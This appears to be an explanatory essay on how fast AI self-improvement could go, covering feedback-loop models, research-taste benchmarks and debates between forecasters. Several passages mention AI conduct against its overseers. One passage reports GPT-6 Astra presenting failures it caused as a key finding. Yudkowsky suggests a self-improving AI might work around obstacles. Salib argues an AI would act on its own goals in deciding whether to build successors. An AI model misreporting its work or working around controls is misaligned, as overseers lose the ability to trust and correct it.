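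The skill also spreads quickly to open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so no company can withdraw a dangerous one or monitor how people use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It is not yet known whether open models will match the large jumps from April onward as quickly.

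### Where the experiment sets the pace

Physical robots have to practise in real time. In an experiment that Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described in 2016, up to 14 robot arms learned to pick up objects by trial and error, making about 800,000 attempts in two months. At that rate, the arms would have needed about nine years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played in nine hours. Developers can buy more arms, and today they also train robots in simulation, where practice can run much faster. But a simulation helps only if it models things like friction and soft materials accurately enough, and people have to check that with real robots.

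Research on living things is harder to speed up. A mouse's pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the young need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so a laboratory gets about five generations a year. A project that needs twenty generations therefore takes about four years, however well it is designed. Similarly, a medical trial can't finish before its follow-up period ends, which may be five years.

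A simple formula shows how much this limits the benefit of faster thinking. If experiments take up a share p of a project's time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Suppose a year-long project consists of ten months of experiments and two months of planning and analysis. If AI does the planning and analysis a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just over ten months, so it finishes only about 1.2 times as fast overall. AI could save more time by choosing experiments more wisely, so that fewer are needed, or by running many side by side, but each experiment would still take as long as before.

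Slow experiments can still lead to a sudden gain. Laboratories spent nearly fifty years working out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, often taking months over a single one. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on those shapes in a few weeks, and in 2020 the system predicted many new shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The experiments had built up the data AlphaFold needed, much as idle chips had built up during the quiet years in factoring. The speed of laboratory work therefore limits how fast a capability can improve only while AI lacks the data it needs.

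"Many years" still fairly describes how long it takes to improve skills that depend on new results from animals, patients or machinery, or to overcome a few mathematical barriers such as 2,048-bit RSA. It also describes early computer chess, when people made every improvement by hand. But recent doubling times for finding and exploiting software flaws are measured in months, so anyone who now assumes that AI will improve slowly at this needs to explain what would slow it down.

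## When improvement speeds up further improvement

A doubling time measured over the past few years may not hold for the next few. A system that now takes five years to double its skill might later take only a few weeks if its help with research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next gain, or fifty years if the difficulty grows faster. Economists have a standard model of how these two effects interact, which they developed for research in general.

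### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which existing ideas affect how quickly people find new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI, with A standing for algorithmic efficiency. A doubles if a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. By the paper's figures, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

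Jones's equation, as Ord writes it, is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the rate. β is greater than zero and reflects how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

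An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1 percent change in an input. For a power such as A^0.5, the elasticity is the exponent, so 1 percent more A gives about 0.5 percent more output. An elasticity of 1 is the threshold here because each doubling of A requires twice the absolute gain of the last. If the rate of improvement also doubles when A doubles, the next doubling takes as long as the last one. If the rate rises by less, the next doubling takes longer.

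With a fixed number of researchers, the elasticity in Jones's model is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Agriculture and semiconductors have kept improving because people kept putting more effort into research.

AI could supply that extra effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and A measures how many AI systems those chips can run. Doubling A then also doubles L, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Progress now speeds up whenever λ is greater than β, even though ideas are still getting harder to find. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer. Ord points out that AI researchers become more numerous in this version but not more intelligent, so it may understate what self-improvement could do.

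### Ten doublings

In practice, people and AI systems do the research together, and a gain can feed back into research by several routes. More efficient algorithms affect the search for further algorithms directly, and also produce more capable models, which help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3 percent, that route contributes 0.6. A direct effect of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1.

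Call this total elasticity E. When E is above 1, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent. Progress then keeps speeding up even if companies add no people or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. (They also allow for an acceleration confined to the skills that help to improve algorithms.)

Suppose the slow flaw-finder does help to build its successors, and its first doubling takes five years. If E stays constant, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before.

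| E | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 7.1 years | 113 years | about 374 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 5 years | 3.5 years | about 12 weeks | about 16.5 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as good. All three systems have doubled once after five years, so someone who saw only that first doubling could not tell whether all ten would take 16.5 years or nearly four centuries. A slow start therefore does not show how quickly later improvement will come. The second doubling gives a better indication, but by the time the fastest system reaches it, more than half of its 16.5 years have passed.

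The time needed for smaller gains depends less on E. The tenfold improvement that would make the flaw-finder dangerous takes about 26 years at E = 0.5, 16.6 years at E = 1 and just under 12 years at E = 1.5. If people need twenty years to replace vulnerable equipment, they finish in time only if E = 0.5.

### Where AI research stands

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research has passed the threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their estimates imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also assumed that efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, so each doubling of efficiency came with a doubling of effort. For efficiency to keep growing at that pace without more people or chips, each 4.5-point gain would have to double research productivity,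 which is roughly 15 percent more productivity per point.

For comparison, they looked at how much Anthropic's models had helped the company's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated the gain at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

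In the table's terms, 9 percent corresponds to an E of about 0.56 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, and closer to 1 if it less than doubles the rate. AI progress is not necessarily slowing down, because companies have been adding people and chips so quickly that a loop too weak to sustain itself could still speed up their work.

The figure of 9 percent per point is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on what staff believed about their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than people's individual tasks do, because it needs computing power as well as labour.

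But an average over sixteen points can hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold productivity gain had come with the last four points, the recent return would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured productivity often enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

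The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one cited estimate is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders don't know how much of its research budget that represents.

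So the calibration doesn't show that AI research is safely below the threshold. It does show that companies would have to measure how much each new model adds to research productivity. Even an exact figure would apply only to the present, because E can rise as AI takes over more kinds of research and fall as other obstacles take effect.

### The time each round takes

If E stayed at 1.5, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 17.1 years. Mathematicians call the point where capability would become infinite a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. He assumes something would stop the process first, and his own work identifies one thing that could.

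AI improves in rounds. In each round, a system finds an improvement, and people or machines build it into a successor and test it. The successor can't start the next round until this is done. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, such as a month or a day, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite too. Larger gains per round make growth faster, but they can't make capability infinite within that period.

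For improvement to reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds of improvement must shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years. In reality, the researchers would at some point have to wait for a factory to make the faster chips.

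A floor on doubling times also slows the flaw-finder's improvement. Suppose that E is 1.5 but no doubling can take less than a year. The first five doublings take 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.25 years, and the next five take a year each, so all ten take about 19 years instead of 16.5. The floor makes little difference over those ten doublings, but the ten after that take ten years instead of about six months.

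This example is stricter than Ord's result, because a minimum generation time doesn't by itself set a minimum doubling time. If a system improved once a year, first twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, its average doubling time would fall from a year to six months and then to three months. Such growth can be extremely fast without ever reaching infinity. Ord argues that we should expect it whenever returns increase but the rounds of improvement can't keep getting shorter.

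Generation times vary widely. In Ord's examples, AI could redesign the software that surrounds a model in seconds and design a better training process in months, but a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. The fastest loops will probably also run out of improvements soonest, because repeatedly rewriting the surrounding software doesn't improve the model itself.

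Ord therefore thinks an explosion with several phases is plausible. Growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over and shortens each round, and then continues at a steady but much higher rate once the rounds are as short as they can get. Eventually it levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. The steady phase could still be too fast for society. In Ord's example, a process that runs ten times as fast as human research would fit a decade of progress into each year, even with no acceleration after the initial change.

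### Past the threshold but still slow

Delays can also keep a self-sustaining process slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of k new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. When Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out far enough, k rose to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, enough time for about fourteen doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

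The team had minutes to act only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the delayed neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the pile and AI differ greatly. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, but nobody can do that for AI. Yudkowsky also notes that bricks don't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI system trying to improve itself might look for ways around an obstacle.

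Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a similar threshold and delay into a model of AI research. It has a reproduction number, much like k:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research skill could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. For example, χ falls if AI proposes more changes than people can check. The term σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra gain leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

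In the basic version of the model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing R. A well-funded project can progress very quickly while R is below 1, and a project whose R has just passed 1 can look ordinary. Burtsev calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that improvement has become self-amplifying.

The delay before an improvement feeds back limits how fast gains can grow. However much money a project has, an extra gain can grow at most R-fold per development cycle. At R = 1.5, it can grow by half every six months if a cycle takes six months, but only every five years if a cycle takes five years. With a cycle that long, the flaw-finder could be past the threshold for a decade and still look like any other slowly improving product. People would then have little reason to suspect that they needed to act, even though they would have plenty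 of time to do so.

Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback, a half-year delay and arbitrary thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. With no feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years. With feedback too weak for R ever to reach 1, it takes about 53 years. In another run, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, and the transition takes about 12 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than six months. Burtsev had no data to estimate the strength of the feedback, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that a short-lived self-amplifying phase can leave a lasting lead.

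The model also allows for several organisations that learn from each other. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.2 times as much in total, so the two laboratories together are past the threshold, although neither is alone. A company that measured only how its improvements led to more of its own could miss that the threshold had been passed.

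### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put far more labour and money into them, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the research problems themselves and not from who is working on them.

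That is a good reason to expect β to be above zero, but the threshold already includes β. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, objected that the amount of AI research could grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. The history of chips shows how this might happen. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling required only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the available research labour, as in Solomonoff's model, labour would have grown much faster than difficulty.

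Chips are a favourable example, because researchers also need factories, equipment and money, and useful ideas may be scarcer in AI software. The usual measure is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. Once AI does the research and nothing else holds it back, software progress can accelerate by itself only if this number exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges include values above and below 1, and they consider the data on both research inputs and results very imperfect.

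More direct evidence comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had been competing. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had almost stopped making progress by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent. This suggests that spending more on the same agents soon stops helping. The result comes from a single run, though, and doesn't show how much further a better model would get, which matters because the agents in a self-improving process would change from one round to the next.

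### Experiments need computing power

AI companies also have to test their ideas, and testing an idea about training usually requires training a model. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If the company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Thorstad expects bottlenecks like this to slow self-improvement, much as slow experiments limit biological research.

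Researchers could respond by running smaller experiments, but these can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales, but only about 1.5 times at small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore show their value only in large, expensive runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would achieve nothing until companies built bigger computers.

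Cunningham and colleagues reply to this too, suggesting that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever larger computers. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody yet knows how well AI labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from past data in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

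Companies can also ease a shortage of chips with revenue from AI. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips that help to produce still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops strengthen the research loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither could alone. But economic loops are slower than the research loop, and outsiders can interrupt them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

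Other bottlenecks would allow a burst of progress and then end it. Suppose that training consists of two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them very likely. While it lasted, a growth spurt would look much like the start of a larger acceleration.

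### How long growth has to last

Many of Thorstad's objections concern how long accelerating growth can last. What he calls the singularity hypothesis requires it to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and points out that fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He expects shortages of energy and capital, and eventually the laws of physics, to slow AI growth in a similar way.

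Ord accepts that there will be limits, but it matters where they are. If AI could improve a millionfold before reaching them, they would do little to reassure anyone worried about the first thousandfold. Another commenter on the summary asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. The reply was that growth that soon stopped would be impressive, as population growth was from 1800 to 2000, but it would not be the break in history that the hypothesis predicts.

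This is a reasonable argument against the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, but it does not rule out smaller explosions. A tenfold gain is enough for the flaw-finder. Growth could speed up for a few years, hit a bottleneck well short of a thousandfold gain, and still outpace a twenty-year programme to replace vulnerable equipment.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo points. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Chess programs gained 42 points a year on average, which doubled their odds of beating a fixed opponent about every 2.9 years. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo but exponential in odds, and neither measures how much a stronger system would help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this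 difficulty by asking how much a better model adds to research productivity, because the units in which they measure capability then cancel out.

### Estimates of the speed

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to use these considerations to estimate how long takeoff would take. Davidson defined takeoff as the period from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. His model combined growing investment in chips with AI doing more and more of the research. The report is now mainly of historical interest because researchers have much more recent data on what AI contributes to its own development.

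Later work considered progress in software separately from progress in chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden asked what would happen if AI fully automated the research on its own software. They estimated a probability of about 60 percent that this would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten.

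These probabilities depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which the paper estimated partly from guesses people gave in interviews. In a discussion of the work, one of the authors agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed, and that the model should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also give more probability to the process ending early. The figures are best read as informed guesses, since nobody has yet observed such a process.

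Software is only one way for AI to improve itself. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also consider AI that designs better chips and AI that automates the whole chain of production, including the factories. These loops could continue even if the software loop never took off or soon ran out of improvements. They would probably start more gradually, because people or robots have to build things in each round, but Davidson and colleagues expect they could eventually become very fast. Years would pass between the early gains, as with the slow flaw-finder.

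## Whether a narrow gain spreads to other abilities

Whether AI improvement speeds itself up depends partly on which skill is improving. An AI that gets better at programming can help build the next AI system, which an AI that only gets better at chess can't do. It also matters whether a gain in one skill brings gains in others. If a skill has neither effect, it is dangerous only if its direct effects are. A skill that has both could change how fast everything else improves, including abilities that seem to be improving slowly today.

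### Chess, proteins and code

A general learning method can produce a skill that stays narrow. AlphaZero's skill at chess does not help to build better AI or carry over to other tasks, although DeepMind used the same learning method for Go and for shogi, a Japanese board game.

Protein design has a much larger effect on the world. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins (about 11 percent) designed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Such proteins could lead to new drugs, but they don't help train the next AI model, except by bringing in money. If protein design ever becomes dangerous, it will be because of what people or AI systems make with it, not because it sets off an intelligence explosion.

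GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose model, though, not a specialised biology system. AI research can improve a skill even if that skill contributes almost nothing to the research, so anyone who tracked only specialised protein models could have missed where the next gain would come from.

A coding agent contributes directly to AI research, which consists largely of writing, running and fixing programs. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, highlights OpenAI's own account of how its research staff took up coding agents this year. Even here, the feedback is strong only if each new agent makes the next round of improvement more productive, and better performance alone doesn't prove that. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A company could produce better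 agents every year with an improver that never gets better.

Gains in programming also carry over to other skills, but unevenly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small compared with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 on the overall index, which suggests that the leading models have improved at both skills together.

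The flaw-finder could resemble either the protein designer or the coding agent. If it can only find flaws, it has a large effect on the world but adds little to AI research beyond a few fixes to research software. But the models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network were general-purpose, and their programming skill also helps build their successors. In such a model, flaw-finding could improve faster because AI research had sped up, even if nobody was working on flaw-finding itself. An estimate based only on past progress in flaw-finding would then underestimate future progress.

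### When research races ahead of everything else

Cunningham and colleagues model two kinds of AI capability. Narrow capability is skill at finding better algorithms for AI, and broad capability is skill at producing economic output. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability helps to find still better algorithms. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't include broad capability, so AI research could keep speeding up while AI became little more useful to the rest of the economy.

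Whether broad capability also speeds up depends on what can be called the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Broad capability accelerates if

E + s > 1

Here E is the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency, and s is the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1 percent rise in efficiency. If the pass-through is constant, s is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic efficiency does. If instead E is 1.3 and s is −0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 23 percent but lowers the growth rate of broad capability by 13 percent. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing eight times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is growing a quarter as fast.

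The pass-through might fall because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Scaling up today's methods might be enough to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms, but not at practical work where good training data are scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues call their two-way split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly extend to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. Finding software flaws is one of these tasks, so the flaw-finder would probably speed up along with AI research.

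A narrow acceleration could shorten the doubling time of a dangerous skill while leaving people's response time almost unchanged. AI would need broad capabilities to speed up the slowest parts of that response, such as passing laws and replacing equipment. Modest effects on the economy could then be a bad sign, because they would mean that AI was not yet much help with this slow work.

### Better than the experts on eight tasks

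AI research is a collection of skills. A taxonomy from Epoch AI divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. Research taste includes choosing which problems to work on, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) supplies the problem and measures only the other two skills.

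Its eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and training language models, and each has a score to maximise. The AI model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, which writes the program, runs it and reports back. The coding agent is the same for everyone. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and their best attempt became the standard for that task.

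The main measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier bears on whether a shortage of chips would slow self-improvement, because a model that learns as much from fewer experiments needs fewer chips.

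The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn put this pace into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model. This raised the probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress from 51 to 88 percent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, which is fair, since the results depend on the assumption that research at AI companies speeds up just as work on a single chip does.

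In the same experiment, the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have rapidly become more efficient at reaching results that experts can also reach, but have been much slower to surpass those results.

The models' ideas weren't very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, a few changed one of those methods, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the tasks may have been too small to show whether AI can invent something new.

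### Not good enough for the job

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. It first gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met, on average, 65 percent of the criteria for human work. That still counts as failure, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

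GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that is particularly relevant to AI research. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks involving judgement.

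Newer models also failed to meet the employee standard when Hong tested them in November. Their results varied more than their general scores would have suggested. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

AI can beat experts at designing experiments and still fall short in an ordinary research job, partly because the tests have different standards. TasteVal measures how efficiently a model raises a score, so a model can make many mistakes along the way and still do well. Epoch AI judges whether the finished work is good enough to use, and one serious mistake can make it unusable.

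The other part is feedback. A model that draws a wrong conclusion in TasteVal can run another experiment and see that its score hasn't improved, but GPT-6 Astra had no score that would have shown its text limit was too low. TasteVal's transcripts show a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

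Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without this feedback by hiding the scoring rule and the scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scores while they worked.

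If the drop is real, it may not slow AI down for long, because a multiplier that doubles every three months would recover from being halved in about three months. But hiding the score makes research only a little messier, since the model is still given the problem to work on. Epoch AI's staff also have to decide what is worth studying and whether a result means anything, and there is no comparable estimate of how quickly models are improving at those judgments.

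### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects the messier parts of research to keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive. In his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI now helps substantially to build AI. But he argues that runaway improvement would require AI to keep improving itself, each gain to lead to a larger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects losses to undermine all three conditions.

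Some of the gain from AI self-improvement is lost because the research that AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Developers have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

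Another obstacle is the difficulty of making good use of many agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Having AI do the planning might not solve this, since similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert also expects disputes over who gets the chips, because companies won't give AI full control of chips worth billions of dollars. He considers this a smaller obstacle.

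TasteVal is consistent with Lambert's argument, because a task with one score and one chip is the kind of work he expects AI to do well. His argument would be weaker if AI also became good at choosing problems and improving many abilities at once.

An earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, contrasts AI research with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo could far surpass people because Go has fixed boundaries and a simple test of success, which AI research lacks. Lambert's team found that a small set of training data for following instructions also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. He saw this as a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. But the narrow gain did spread to other abilities, and AI agents that tested many more sets of data might make such lucky finds more often.

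A commenter who thinks a rapid, software-driven explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario Lambert was criticising, already assumes that messy research is hard. In that scenario, automating programming speeds up AI research only about fivefold, and the commenter expected more like threefold. The scenario also assumes that, without AI's help, people would need about five more years to build AI that can do all of the research. Speedups of 25-fold or more come only after such AI exists. If the commenter is right, Lambert and the forecasters disagree mainly about how long AI will take to master the messy parts, and how much each step towards that will help.

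### From better research to better everything

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that narrow AI could still produce broad gains. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. It does well at tasks whose results computers can check, but these include much of AI research, and better learning methods tend to work in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it later proved good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful much more widely.

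Patel considers GPT-6 still narrow because it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. Yet it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If AIs with a narrow skill at AI research made as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, they would soon produce much broader AI.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat on and creating the data to train for it. Patel replies that general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more than better model designs did of the progress in pretraining, the stage at which models learn from large amounts of text. But the data improved mainly through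 better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer for skills that AI can learn from text or practise on a computer. It is weaker for robotics and biology, where new data often have to come from machines or living cells. People also adapted the methods in Patel's examples to one field after another, and it isn't clear how much of that work AI could do. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Patel expects a high pass-through from better algorithms to broad capability. GPT-6.2's protein designs support him, but gains can be uneven: two models with similar general scores were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks.

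Lambert and Patel disagree much less about a skill like flaw-finding. Both expect AI to keep improving quickly at tasks where a computer can check the result, so the flaw-finding AI could improve quickly even if Lambert is right about research as a whole.

### Whether an AI would build its successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts a different assumption, that an AI able to build a better one would do so. Salib, a law professor, starts from the usual argument for AI risk. A highly capable system with the wrong goals would threaten people, and nobody knows how to give it the right ones reliably. But an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor has the same problem. (Salib treats words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it has feelings.)

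The AI could not solve this just by training its successor the way people trained it. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster, and learns to value casting instead. The developers get more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards the successor is wasting metal it could have bent. Exact copies may not help either, because they would compete with each other if each valued only the metal it bent itself.

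The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that a successor has the intended goals. Salib considers recognising the danger the easiest, because most people can understand the argument but very few can advance AI. Ensuring a successor's goals is probably the hardest, since nobody has managed it. An AI that gained these abilities from easiest to hardest would see the danger before it could build a successor, and would then wait until it could do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human level, at least if AI systems have any influence over it, which could give people time to solve the problem of ensuring a successor's goals first.

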